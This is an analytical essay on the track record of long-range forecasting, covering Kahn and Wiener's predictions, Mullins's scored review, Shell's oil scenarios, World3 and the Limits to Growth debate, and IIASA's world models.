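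This relies heavily on a loose phrase, and people who write "give or take a factor of five" may not have checked whether their two lists overlap. The *Daedalus* article offers more direct support, since Kahn and Wiener introduced the list there as a hundred areas in which innovation "will almost certainly occur". Even this can be read as a weaker claim, because some innovation in the area of hibernation is more probable than hibernation itself, and the heading above the list calls the innovations only "likely". But an accuracy of 45 per cent is too low for any of these descriptions. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, and their wording makes it impossible to determine by how much.

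Muehlhauser attaches three caveats. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same hundred items, so there is no baseline for telling bold forecasts from obvious ones. Many items were vague enough for the judges to disagree about them. Finally, Kahn and Wiener denied in the book that they were trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, although Muehlhauser finds hundreds of statements in it that he thinks read most naturally as predictions.

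Albright also sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50 per cent in any other field. He attributed this to trends already visible in 1967, when the technologies behind computing were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. These improvements drew in more users and inventors, which kept the trend going. Extrapolation also worked in other fields when someone had measured a steady process. In the same issue of Daedalus, the oceanographer Roger Revelle correctly projected that the air in 2000 would contain about 25 per cent more carbon dioxide than in 1900.

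The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, drew a different lesson from the futurology of the 1960s. He argued that electronics was an extraordinary sector and had misled people into exaggerating how fast everything else was changing. Both points matter for AI because it depends on computing, but its predicted effects extend to medicine, industry and war. Even within computing, cheaper equipment was a poor guide to progress in machine intelligence. Kahn and Wiener's list included computers serving, to some degree, as a "general intellectual collaborator" by 2000. Chatbot users today would recognise that description, but hardly any computer users in 2000 would have.

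### A wider scored record

Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds much of the research on AI risk. The foundation also commissioned a broader check, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, all looking at least ten years ahead, and established the outcome of 435. A forecast counted as a success if its date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35 per cent) succeeded. The success rate was 12 of 32 for *The Year 2000* and roughly one in six for RAND's 1964 Delphi study. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did no worse than those for ten.

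Leaving out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, the results were as follows.

| Method | Successes | Rate | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert judgement | 10 of 61 | 16% | 1 |

The last column shows why this comparison is weak evidence that trends beat scenarios or that scenarios beat experts. The "expert judgement" forecasts come almost entirely from the 1964 Delphi study, and the "qualitative trend analysis" forecasts come from a single NASA report on space technology. The methods also covered different subjects. Forecasts about the economy were the least successful, at 18 per cent, and more than half of them came from games and scenarios.

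Mullins also concluded that every method was better than guessing, but her test could only show that a method was clearly worse. She calculated that picking dates at random would succeed 21 per cent of the time, assumed that each method was at least this good, and looked for strong evidence against that assumption. Expert judgement passed even though it scored below 21 per cent, because the shortfall was too small to count as strong evidence. Trend analysis, models and scenarios scored well above 21 per cent, by more than luck would easily explain if the forecasts were independent. However, many were not independent, since dozens came from the same document, and picking dates at random is a very weak baseline.

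The sharpest dispute over futurists' record has been about AI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and people kept replying that nobody can see that far ahead. He asked the firm Arb Research to collect predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories rather than for the accuracy of their predictions. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* covers the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. Of those that Arb could mark as right or wrong, Asimov got 44 per cent right, Clarke 47 per cent and Heinlein 32 per cent. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected ground vehicles to be moving towards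 travelling a foot or two above the surface.

Karnofsky's view of Kahn and Wiener follows from this. He grants that past forecasters were overconfident, but he thinks they could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. He thinks today's AI forecasters should do better, because they survey researchers, spend thousands of hours on reports and practise calibration. Even if they do no better than Asimov, he argues, their predictions would have about a 50% chance of coming true, which is high enough to take them seriously.

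The blogger Dan Luu came to nearly the opposite conclusion after grading the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Many had been too vague to grade. Among the rest, Patrick Dixon did best with 10 per cent, ahead of Ray Kurzweil with 7 per cent and Michio Kaku with 3 per cent. Luu accused Karnofsky of rounding up, partly because Karnofsky had dropped the category of "ambiguous or near miss", even though near misses are wrong. Counting that whole category as failures, which is harsher than Luu proposed, lowers Asimov's score to 35 per cent, Clarke's to 40 and Heinlein's to 28. Luu's other complaint, which is harder to quantify, was that Arb had marked as right some passages that were not really predictions. One was about something that "may well" happen, which would be true whatever happened.

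Luu concedes that after the corrections the three writers would still score well above his own futurists. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whom to grade and how strictly. Luu also gives the best reason not to compare such percentages, which is that we can't learn much about a forecaster's skill from a success rate unless we know how hard the questions were. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, has won 23 bets out of 23, mostly by waiting for other people to make rash claims and betting against them.

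Karnofsky has a good answer to people who believe long-range prediction is hopeless. His answer doesn't support any particular date for advanced AI, and Luu is right that adding a probability to a weak analysis doesn't strengthen it.

Such scores also cover only what somebody thought to predict. If all hundred of Kahn and Wiener's innovations had arrived on time, the list would have scored 100 percent, and its readers would have been just as unprepared for the end of the Soviet Union. The scores don't measure whether people who acted on the forecasts did better than people who ignored them, either.

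### Shell before the oil shock

Pierre Wack, a French planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, cared mainly about what people did with his scenarios. He knew Kahn's work, but he wrote for a small group of senior managers whose beliefs he could study and who had to order refineries and tankers. At the start of the 1970s, his first scenarios combined the obvious uncertainties into several neat futures, and the managers could do little with them.

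In 1972 Pierre Wack and his colleagues at Shell asked what the oil-exporting governments wanted. Demand was growing quickly, the United States no longer had spare capacity, and some of the largest exporters already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Wack thought the main consequence was already settled, as a flood downstream is once heavy rain has fallen in the mountains, and that only its timing was uncertain.

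Most of the managers expected oil to stay cheap and plentiful. Wack disagreed, and wrote a scenario that spelled out what would have to happen for them to be right: enormous new discoveries, exporters content to pump whatever their customers wanted, and no accident in a market without spare capacity. He called these conditions miracles. A manager who still wanted to order a refinery on the old assumptions now had to believe that all three would occur.

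In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab exporters cut oil production and embargoed the United States. By January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Wack wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 that Shell's managers understood what was happening sooner than their competitors and adjusted their investments faster. Peter Schwartz, who took over Shell's scenario work in the 1980s, later popularised the story that Shell had risen from one of the weaker large oil companies to one of the strongest.

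Wack and Schwartz knew better than any outsider what happened in those meetings, but they were also describing their own profession's greatest success, and Schwartz went on to sell scenario planning as a consultant. We also can't observe how Shell would have done without scenarios, and it had other advantages in the 1970s. For example, it owned less Middle Eastern oil relative to its sales than some of its rivals, so it had less to lose when governments nationalised the fields. It was also possible to see the danger without scenarios. James Akins, an oil expert at the US State Department, warned of it in April 1973 in a *Foreign Affairs* article titled "The Oil Crisis: This Time the Wolf Is Here".

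To show that the scenarios helped, a historian would need records of particular decisions from before October 1973, evidence that managers would otherwise have decided differently, and a comparison with other companies that faced the same choices. The familiar story contains very little of this. Shell has supported scenario planning for half a century, which suggests that its managers found the work useful, but the company was badly unprepared for public anger in 1995 over its plan to sink the Brent Spar oil platform. Wack's scenarios plausibly helped Shell react faster in 1973, but nobody has shown that they explain its later success.

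### "Scenarios are not predictions"

Kahn was frank about the appeal of not predicting. At a meeting of the Commission on the Year 2000, recorded in Daedalus, he said that people who wrongly describe a future world bear less responsibility than people who recommend a policy. Forecasters who were more specific took a real risk. The New York Review of Books singled out the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool's 1965 forecast for the commission that the fighting in Vietnam would peter out around 1967 in "a substantial American victory".

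The same defence is now routine. Hines writes in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* that when clients ask futurists about their track record, the futurists explain that they don't make predictions, then try to steer the conversation from accuracy to stimulating people to think. He admits that they often have no credible answer if the client persists. Many forecasts belong to the clients and stay secret, and futurists have little incentive to go back to old ones. *The Limits to Growth* also denied that it was making predictions, as did *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI development.

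To his credit, Hines went back in 2009 and graded 107 forecasts about 2025 that he and two colleagues had published in 1997. One of his grades shows that a forecaster can be candid about the evidence and still mark his own work generously. The forecast was that energy use per person in the advanced countries would fall to 66 per cent of its 1990 level. Hines noted that this would not happen if present trends continued, but he marked it "on track" because the public was becoming more conscious of limits. Energy use per person in those countries as a whole never came close to falling that far.

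A scenario writer can reasonably refuse to be judged on accuracy if the scenarios can fail in some other way. Kahn's war scenarios failed if they exposed no weakness in the plan, and Wack's failed if managers went on ordering refineries as before. *The Year 2000* had no such test, so its disclaimer mostly made it harder to show that the book had failed. The disclaimer was also hard to reconcile with a list of innovations that Kahn and Wiener called almost certain.

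Shell's case shows how one-sided the defence can be. The 1972 scenarios are famous because a prediction came true, and hardly anyone would remember them if oil had stayed at three dollars a barrel, however much they had broadened the managers' thinking. Wack earned some of that fame, because he told the managers that cheap oil would take miracles, which made clear that he did not believe in that future. Writers who present several futures can take the same risk of being wrong by giving each one a rough probability, or by naming in advance the events that would count against it.

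## World3 and The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972, is the best-known product of the futurology boom, and people still disagree about whether it is coming true. It was based on a computer model called World3. Scenario writers can leave out much of their reasoning, but people who build a computer model have to write down every assumption as an equation or a number. A critic with a copy of the program can then change an assumption and run the model again, and critics began doing this with World3 soon after the book appeared.

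### From World2 to World3

Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on automatic control and invented the magnetic memory that dominated computing for about twenty years. In 1956 he moved to MIT's management school and began applying the engineering idea of feedback to companies. He argued, for example, that waves of hiring and layoffs could arise because managers reacted to changes in sales too late or too strongly. In his method, which he called system dynamics, a modeller describes a system as stocks, such as people or factories, and flows that fill or drain them, such as births and deaths. The size of a stock also affects the flows, which creates a feedback loop. A computer calculates, step by step, how the stocks change over time.

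In the summer of 1970, Forrester attended a meeting of the Club of Rome. Brian Hayes describes what followed in *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012). Forrester sketched a model of the world on the flight home, and within weeks he had a working program, World2. The club offered to sponsor the work, but he continued independently and published the model in *World Dynamics* (1971). His former student Dennis Meadows led the club's own project at MIT, funded by the Volkswagen Foundation. This team built World3 and presented the results to the general public in *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972). A technical volume with the full equations followed in 1974.

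World3 has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. Of its roughly 150 equations, 12 are level equations, which calculate the size of a stock, and 21 are rate equations, which calculate a flow. The rest are auxiliary equations that pass information between stocks and flows. About a dozen of them, for instance, link the amount of capital in the service industries to its effect on the death rate. The equations contain more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values.

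In DYNAMO, the programming language of the original model, a level equation looks like this:

V.K = V.J + DT × (IN.JK − OUT.JK)

V is the stock, J and K are successive moments, DT is the time between them, and IN and OUT are the flows during that time. Using rough figures for 1970 and a DT of one year, a population of 3,600 million plus 125 million births minus 50 million deaths gives 3,675 million. This is uncontroversial bookkeeping, and the difficult part is deciding what determines the births and deaths.

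World3's modellers made life expectancy depend on food, health services, pollution and crowding. They multiplied the four effects and kept the result between 20 and 80 years. Hayes points out in American Scientist that adding the effects instead can give dramatically different results. If health services disappear, a sum loses only their contribution, whereas a product would fall to zero without the lower limit. He found many such decisions buried in the program.

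Meadows and colleagues had hardly any data for some of the relationships in World3. They admitted that they did not know how global pollution would affect life expectancy. They tried several curves, found that the choice made little difference to the model's overall behaviour, and kept one in which ten times the then-current pollution has almost no effect and a hundred times has a great effect. This simple sensitivity analysis is a reasonable way to handle one unknown curve, but it doesn't show what happens when dozens of guesses are wrong together.

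### Why growth overshoots

World3 usually produces overshoot, in which population and industry grow past the level the planet can support and then fall back. This happens because growth is fast and the consequences of actions are delayed.

Suppose that emissions of a poison grow by 7 per cent a year, as world industrial output did in the 1960s. Above a certain level they make people ill, but only after twenty years, which is about the delay that Meadows and colleagues gave for some causes of cancer. By the time doctors see the first cases, emissions are nearly four times the harmful level. If emissions had grown by 1 per cent a year, they would be only 22 per cent above it. The same delay is therefore much more dangerous when growth is fast.

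Reducing pollution also takes time. In a separate simulation, the MIT team modeled a worldwide phase-out of the insecticide DDT between 1970 and 2000. The amount in fish kept rising for more than ten years and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995.

Overshoot can end in a gentle return to the limit or in swings around it. It ends in collapse if the excess destroys part of what supported the growth, as when too many deer strip the plants from their range and the soil washes away. World3 can collapse in this way because its stock of non-renewable resources can only shrink.

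### The arithmetic of running out

The book's most quoted numbers came from a short calculation for 19 minerals and fuels, not from World3. People usually estimated how long a reserve would last by dividing it by current annual use. In 1970 the world mined 1.85 million tonnes of chromium ore a year and had known reserves of about 775 million tonnes, enough for about 420 years at that rate. But use was growing by 2.6 per cent a year.

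Let s be the number of years a reserve would last at constant use, and r the annual growth rate of use. If the world uses C tonnes in the first year, it will have used about C(e^(rt) − 1)/r tonnes after t years. The reserve is sC tonnes. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the "exponential index":

t = ln(rs + 1)/r

For chromium, rs + 1 is 0.026 × 420 + 1, or 11.92. Its natural logarithm is 2.48, and dividing that by 0.026 gives a t of 95 years. If the reserve were five times larger, s would be 2,100 and t would be about 154. The extra ore would last 1,680 years at constant use, but would postpone exhaustion by only 59 years if use kept growing.

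The Limits to Growth calculated how long known reserves of each resource would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. The result was 9 years for gold and 20 years for oil, or 29 and 50 years with five times the reserves. The arithmetic is right and makes the danger of steady growth vivid, but it was a poor guide to actual shortages. Known reserves are only the deposits that companies have already found and can extract at a profit, and companies keep looking for more. The book listed 455 billion barrels of oil. The world has since burned well over a trillion, and known reserves are now around 1.7 trillion.

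The popular claim that Meadows and colleagues predicted oil would run out by 1992 is unfair, though. They wrote that a resource's availability depended on much more than the index, and they built a more detailed model that included ore grades, extraction costs, better mining technology and substitution by other metals. In that model, a resource like chromium lasted 125 years, and doubling the reserve extended this to 145. The price rose slowly at first and then very steeply, and use followed a bell-shaped curve.

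### What World3 produced

The "standard run" assumed no great change in human values or in the way the world economy worked. It started in 1900 and roughly matched the known figures up to 1970. It also assumed that resources in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. In the model, as industry grows, it has to put a growing share of its capital into extracting poorer ores, until new investment no longer covers wear and tear. Industry then collapses, followed by agriculture and services, which have come to depend on it for fertiliser, fuel and equipment. Population keeps rising for a while and then falls as the death rate climbs.

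The team then tried to rescue the world with technology, starting in 1975 in most cases.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Shortage of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new material to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Shortage of food |
| The same, with crop yields doubled as well | Pollution |
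| Recycling and pollution control, with perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Shortage of food, about 20 years later |
| All of these together | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution at once, before 2100 |

The team found no set of policies that prevented collapse in World3 if population and industry kept growing until something stopped them. The Limits to Growth recommended that people deliberately limit both, and begin soon.

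*The Limits to Growth* sold 12 million copies in 37 languages according to Resilience, an environmental website, or 10 million according to Hayes. *Newsweek* announced on its cover that the world was "Running Out of Everything", and the 1973 oil shock seemed to confirm this, although that shortage came from a political decision by exporters, not from depleted reserves. The *New York Times* reviewers, three professors at Columbia University, called the book "empty and misleading". One of them, Leonard Ross, told the interviewer in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974) that *The Limits to Growth* was bold and ambitious but fell far short of decent standards of scholarly inquiry.

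Forrester advised a congressional committee to curtail investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. Asking a government to invest less in food because of a computer model requires a very high standard of proof, and specialists did not think he met it. At RAND, Allen (1975) concluded in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated their model's suitability for making policy. By 1976 the Club of Rome itself had changed its tone, according to Resources' essay *Limits to the Growth Debate*, which saw no global physical limits to growth within any period relevant to policy.

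### One improvement or a rate of improvement

The most thorough early critique came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, an interdisciplinary group under the economist Christopher Freeman. Its members were the first people outside the project to obtain the technical documentation, and they published *Models of Doom* in 1973. The Yale economist William Nordhaus attacked World2 the same year in "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data". *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* (Cassen and Cointe, 2022) recounts that both the Sussex group and Nordhaus found that small changes in the rate of technical progress altered the models' behaviour, sometimes enough to remove the collapse.

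This seems to contradict the table above, in which technology never helps for long. The results differ because the MIT team mostly added one-time improvements, while the critics let technology keep improving. Exponential growth eventually outweighs any single improvement, however large, but improvement that is also exponential can offset it. Take an industry that grows by 7 per cent a year, doubling its output every ten years. If engineers cut its pollution per unit of output to a quarter and then stop, total pollution is back where it started after twenty years. If they instead cut pollution per unit by 6.5 per cent every year, total pollution stays almost constant.

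*Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992) showed that doubling resources or crop yields in the experiments in *The Limits to Growth* left the cause of the decline unchanged, so it is not surprising that every run ended badly.

In a reply to the Sussex group, the MIT team explained that it had sorted technologies into those already in use, those feasible but not in use, and those not yet feasible. It built the first two kinds into the model's relationships or tested them. It left out the third because the modellers were uneasy about staking society's future on technologies that nobody had invented and whose side effects nobody could assess.

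A cautious planner advising a government might reasonably refuse to count on inventions that may never come. But a model built on that refusal describes what would happen if invention largely stopped. The Limits to Growth presented its conclusion as what would probably happen if present trends continued, and continuing invention was one of those trends. Rescher had said in 1967 that nobody had a model of invention, and the MIT team dealt with this gap by assuming there would be very little of it.

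### Nordhaus and the reply of 1974

Nordhaus told Oltmans that Forrester assumed population grows faster as people get richer, when almost every study had found the opposite. He said Forrester also allowed for no technical change and treated people as "dumb lemmings" who carry on as before when resources run short, because the model had no prices to make firms economise or recycle. Nordhaus also thought that "we worship at the temple of the foolish computer", accepting claims from it that nobody would accept from a person.

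Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) answered Nordhaus's attack in *The debate on World dynamics*, published in *Policy Sciences*. They accused him of judging the model's relationships one at a time, when its behaviour came from how they interacted. The blogger eoinaldo, in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, summarises their main argument and mentions an allegation that the *Economic Journal*, which had printed the attack, gave Forrester no right of reply.

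They had a point about population. In World2 the birth rate depends on food, crowding, pollution and the material standard of living. More food raises it and more goods lower it, so a graph that varies one factor and holds the others constant can't be compared directly with historical data, where all the factors change at once. The criticism is even weaker when applied to World3, where the desired number of children falls as industrial output per person rises, after a delay of a generation or two.

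The same defence doesn't work for technology, because interactions between the model's relationships can't produce technological improvement that none of them includes. A writer for Resilience argues that Nordhaus understood nothing about complex systems, and that economists expect smooth change where real systems sometimes crash. Such crashes are a reason to take the possibility of collapse seriously, but they aren't evidence that World3 correctly describes the conditions for it.

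Each side is partly right about prices. World3 had no markets, but it did adapt in some ways. For example, when food per person fell below what people wanted, capital moved into agriculture. The model lacked an easy way to replace a scarce input with a plentiful one. However, the detailed chromium model included both prices and substitution, and the resource still became unaffordable. Adding prices to World3 would therefore not automatically have prevented collapse, because the result depends on how good the substitutes are.

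Nordhaus gave the clearest statement of this in 1992, when the MIT team published a sequel called *Beyond the Limits*. He wrote down a simple growth model with labour, capital, land and a dwindling stock of resources. Output per person keeps growing as long as

h > (1 − ω − δ)n + λμ

Here h is the annual rate of technical progress, n is population growth and μ is the fraction of the remaining resources used each year. The shares of labour, capital and natural resources in production are ω, δ and λ, which he put at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. If population grows by 1 per cent a year and resources shrink by 0.5 per cent, technology has to improve by 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25 per cent a year. The historical rate in rich countries was 1 to 2 per cent.

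Nordhaus had also made an optimistic assumption, so this margin may be less comfortable than it looks. His formula, a Cobb-Douglas production function, lets capital and labour replace scarce resources without limit, so resources keep a one-tenth weight in the formula however little is left. If each unit of output instead needs a minimum amount of some resource, the economy declines along with that resource unless technology keeps reducing the minimum. The economy also declines if each unit of output always produces a fixed amount of some pollutant and the world cannot survive above a certain level of it.

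Nordhaus acknowledged that critics would have gone too far if they had claimed the pessimistic scenario could not happen, and that a price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it. Researchers have to measure how fast technology improves and how easily people can do without a scarce material. Neither his model nor World3 could settle these questions, because each had one answer built in.

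### Lumping, guessing and running backwards

World3 had one population, one resource and one pollutant for the whole world. The single resource combined oil, iron, diamonds and building stone, and the single pollutant stood for everything from pesticides to radioactive waste. Meadows and colleagues argued that this kept the model understandable, and that each real resource would follow the same general pattern at its own pace. But if resources ran short at different times, people could switch from one to the next, which a model with one resource cannot show. World3 also could not show a famine in one region and plenty in another, so in 1974 a second report to the Club of Rome, by Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel, divided the world into regions.

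The team's general answer to complaints about its data was that the structure of the feedback loops determines whether a system oscillates, levels off or collapses, and that the exact numbers affect only the timing. If this were true, 400 rough constants would do little harm. Sam Cole and Robert Curnow of the Sussex group tested the claim and found that the results were very sensitive to the chosen values. Cole also complained that World3 had three times as many equations as World2 without better data to support them. As far as he could tell, the only real data in World2 were the world population figures for 1900 and 1970.

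The MIT team did no statistical analysis of the errors, so a reader could not learn from the book whether collapse followed from nearly all reasonable values of the constants or only from a narrow selection. Nordhaus showed why this matters with a toy model of births, workers and output. By changing two numbers, he got steady growth, regular swings or fluctuations with no pattern. If a model that small can surprise its builder, it's hard to be confident about the behaviour of one with 150 equations. But he credited the MIT team with documenting its work extremely carefully, "unlike most models", and critics could not have tested the model without that documentation.

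In their most famous test, Cole and Curnow ran the models backwards and got unrealistic pictures of the past. This is less damaging than it sounds, because any model with stabilising feedback tends to erase small differences as it runs forwards and magnify them in reverse. Similarly, a hot cup of coffee and a lukewarm one both end up at room temperature, so nobody can tell from the cold coffee how hot it used to be.

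A fairer test is to start the model earlier and run it forwards. According to eoinaldo, starting it in 1850 instead of 1900 produced a collapse in 1970. World statistics for 1850 are mostly guesses, so how much this counts against the model depends on the starting values. But it suggests that the model behaved well between 1900 and 1970 partly because its builders chose to start it in 1900.

### "None of these computer outputs is a prediction"

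*The Limits to Growth* says several times that its model runs are not exact predictions. It leaves the vertical scales off its graphs, and the Club of Rome's commentary in the same book says the project was not "a piece of futurology". Meadows and colleagues compared their aim with knowing that a ball thrown into the air will slow down, turn and fall, without knowing how high it will go or when it will land.

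The distinction is real, since people can often foresee the general course of events without being able to date it. But *The Limits to Growth* went further, stating that unless the way the world worked changed in some major way, "population and industrial growth will certainly stop within the next century". It called a sudden and uncontrollable decline the most probable result. Dennis Meadows was just as blunt, saying "We are certainly going to stop growing" in a press report that Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976) reprinted.

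These are predictions, with a condition and a deadline around 2072. The condition makes them hard to refute because the book never said how much change would be enough. A defender can always say that some change since 1972 was a major one. Slower population growth, cleaner industry and more efficient use of materials might all qualify.

The team's conclusion also went further than they thought the model could. They had drawn its social relationships from a period of growth and expected people to behave differently once incomes began to fall, so they wrote that the model was valid only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins. By their own account, then, they could use World3 to learn something about the end of growth but not about what the world would look like afterwards, which was the part that frightened readers. Writing in American Scientist, Hayes, who thinks the book's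 message is worth listening to, calls the model "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument". Some of the world modellers later criticised their own field in similar terms.

Forrester and a student defined the aim of testing a model as "transferred confidence in a model's usefulness as a basis for policy change". Governments never gained that confidence in World3. Climate modellers, who started at about the same time and also simulate flows and feedbacks decades ahead, won much more confidence, partly because they could build on known physics and long series of measurements.

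### Fifty years of data

When reporters asked about the quality of his numbers, Dennis Meadows answered that the model matched actual trends from 1900 to 1970, according to Creative Computing. The team already knew those trends when it chose the model's constants, so the match was a weak test. Comparing the model's projections with data from after 1972 is a better test.

The sharpest failure comes from the 1992 sequel. Its authors updated the model by lowering birth rates, reducing the use of resources per unit of output and making a few other changes. Nordhaus obtained the program and read off the results of the base run, in which the world continues without major changes of policy:

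- Food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 per cent over the next three decades. By the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's estimates, the world's daily food supply rose from roughly 2,700 kilocalories per person in the mid-1990s to nearly 3,000 in the early 2020s.
- Industrial output per person peaks around 2010 and then falls by about 4 per cent a year, which would have made it some 40 per cent lower by 2023. UN figures show that manufacturing output per person, after inflation, rose by about a sixth between 2015 and 2023 alone.

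The second comparison is rough because it was never quite clear what "industrial output" meant. When Nordhaus pointed out that the sequel's ideal income of $350 a year would leave everyone about as poor as people in Somalia or Chad, Dennis Meadows told him that the figure referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. But a fall of 40 per cent is not continued growth under any reasonable definition. The food forecast went wrong almost immediately, since the book came out two years before the predicted peak.

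A defender can answer that the model's timing was never meant to be exact, which is consistent with what the modellers said in 1972. But then a close match between the model's curves and the data is only weak evidence for the model, because a match also depends on timing.

Turner (2008) compared the original World3 scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and reported that the standard run agreed well with the main trends. Herrington (2021) repeated the comparison with newer data and found that the closest runs were the one with doubled resources and the one with very rapid technical progress. The run in which the world deliberately stabilised itself fitted worst.

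The two runs that fitted best in Herrington's study end quite differently. Pollution causes a collapse in the run with doubled resources, while in the run with rapid technical progress industry declines but the overall downturn is much milder. Herrington could not use the data to distinguish between them because the runs had barely begun to diverge.

The chromium example shows why this happens. If use grows by 2.6 per cent a year, the known reserve runs out after 95 years, and a reserve five times as large runs out after 154. Annual use is identical in both cases for the first 95 years. Somebody who checked the first forecast after fifty years would therefore find a perfect fit but learn nothing about how much ore was left. A forecast of endless growth would fit equally well.

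World3's fit to data from the growth phase is a partial test of the model, since it would have fit poorly if population had stopped growing in 1980. But testing the predicted collapse requires data that would differ between a collapsing world and a growing one. The same applies to any forecast that a steady trend will break, including forecasts that AI progress will suddenly accelerate, because years of data that match the trend are little evidence for or against a later break.

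One such piece of evidence is the effort needed to extract resources, which in the standard run eventually deprives industry of investment. Nordhaus looked at output per hour of work in American extractive industries between 1973 and 1989. It rose by 6.0 per cent a year in copper mining, 4.3 per cent in iron and 3.4 per cent in coal, compared with 0.7 per cent in nonfarm business. In oil and gas it fell by 3.5 per cent a year, as one would expect if the best fields were being depleted, though shale drilling later took American oil and gas production to record levels. The mechanism behind the standard run is therefore real, but over these years technology more than offset it in most of the industries he examined.

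Admirers also credit the book with foreseeing climate change. It projected about 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2000, close to the measured figure of about 370. But World3 had a single generic pollutant and no climate, so the forecast can't be used to judge the model. The book's simple extrapolation of population was less accurate, at around 7 billion in 2000 against an actual 6.1 billion.

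In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's constants to fit the data up to the present. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, with most of the peaks somewhat higher and a few years later than before. This shows that the model can match recent history and still produce a collapse, but not that the data require one, because Nebel's team changed only the constants and kept the structure that the Sussex group and Nordhaus had objected to. One advantage of their version over the original is that it puts the turning point in the near future, so people will soon be able to check it.

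Half a century after World3, system dynamics modellers still disagreed about what makes a world model acceptable. The Club of Rome has backed a new one, Earth4All. A group headed by K. Vala Ragnarsdottir wrote in *Earth4All model review* (2024) that preset values dominate the model and that it is not really a system dynamics model. They found that two of its main scenarios "wreck the world after 2100" because the preset values stop in that year. Earth4All (2024) replied that the dispute continued an old debate between subschools about the purpose and correct practice of modelling, and that "religious" wars were to be expected among people attempting something so difficult.

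## IIASA's modelling conferences and the test of its energy study

In October 1972, seven months after *The Limits to Growth* appeared, twelve national scientific organisations from both sides of the Iron Curtain founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. Some people expected it to build its own world model, but its leaders preferred to host other people's. Its first director, Howard Raiffa, promised to be a "friendly critic" who endorsed none of them. Between 1974 and 1977 the institute held five conferences where rival teams presented their models. *Groping in the Dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982) describes these meetings and a sixth that reviewed the whole field.

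### Two answers to World3

Mihajlo Mesarovic, an engineer in Cleveland, and Eduard Pestel, an engineer in Hannover who helped run the Club of Rome, presented their model first. It had ten regions that traded with each other, and it used methods that specialists in each subject already accepted. Mesarovic and Pestel thought a program should not simulate political choices, so an official sat at a terminal, chose an oil price or a population policy, and saw the calculated consequences. Mesarovic's group gave 24 such demonstrations in 18 countries, many of them to prime ministers and other senior officials.

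In one run of Mesarovic and Pestel's model, delaying a population policy in South Asia from 1990 to 1995 caused as many as 150 million additional child deaths. A critic could trace a result like this back to its assumptions. But Mesarovic and Pestel also concluded that narrow nationalism was futile and that people needed a new "world consciousness". According to *Groping in the Dark*, most of these broader conclusions came from the two men's own thinking and not directly from the computer. John Richardson, one of the book's editors, had worked on the model himself.

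The Bariloche model, named after the Argentine foundation where a team built it, grew out of Latin American scholars' objections to early results from MIT. The scholars argued that two-thirds of humanity already lived in a crisis of hunger and bad housing, and that stopping growth would preserve the existing inequality. They asked whether every region could meet its people's basic needs if governments put those needs first. The targets included 3,000 calories a day, twelve years of schooling and a house of fifty square metres for each family. For each year, the program divided labour and capital between food, housing, education and other sectors to maximise life expectancy. In the model, if the new policies began in 1980, Latin America would meet the targets in the early 1990s and Africa in 2008, while Asia would fall short. The team left natural resources out of the program because it had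 argued separately that they would not run out.

William Nordhaus, a critic of World2, liked the goal, but in *World Modelling from the Bottom Up* (1975) he criticised the program for calculating only one year ahead. He imagined a society that lives on a fixed stock of some resource. A planner who cares only about this year's life expectancy will use up the whole stock at once, and the society will then collapse. The Bariloche runs avoided this kind of result because the team had forced investment to stay between 21 and 25 per cent of national output until people's basic needs were met. How much to give up now for later benefit is perhaps the central question in planning a poor country's development, and the team had largely answered it before the program started. In the team's Latin American results, published in 1976, investment is exactly 25 per cent in 2000, 2020, 2040 and 2060.

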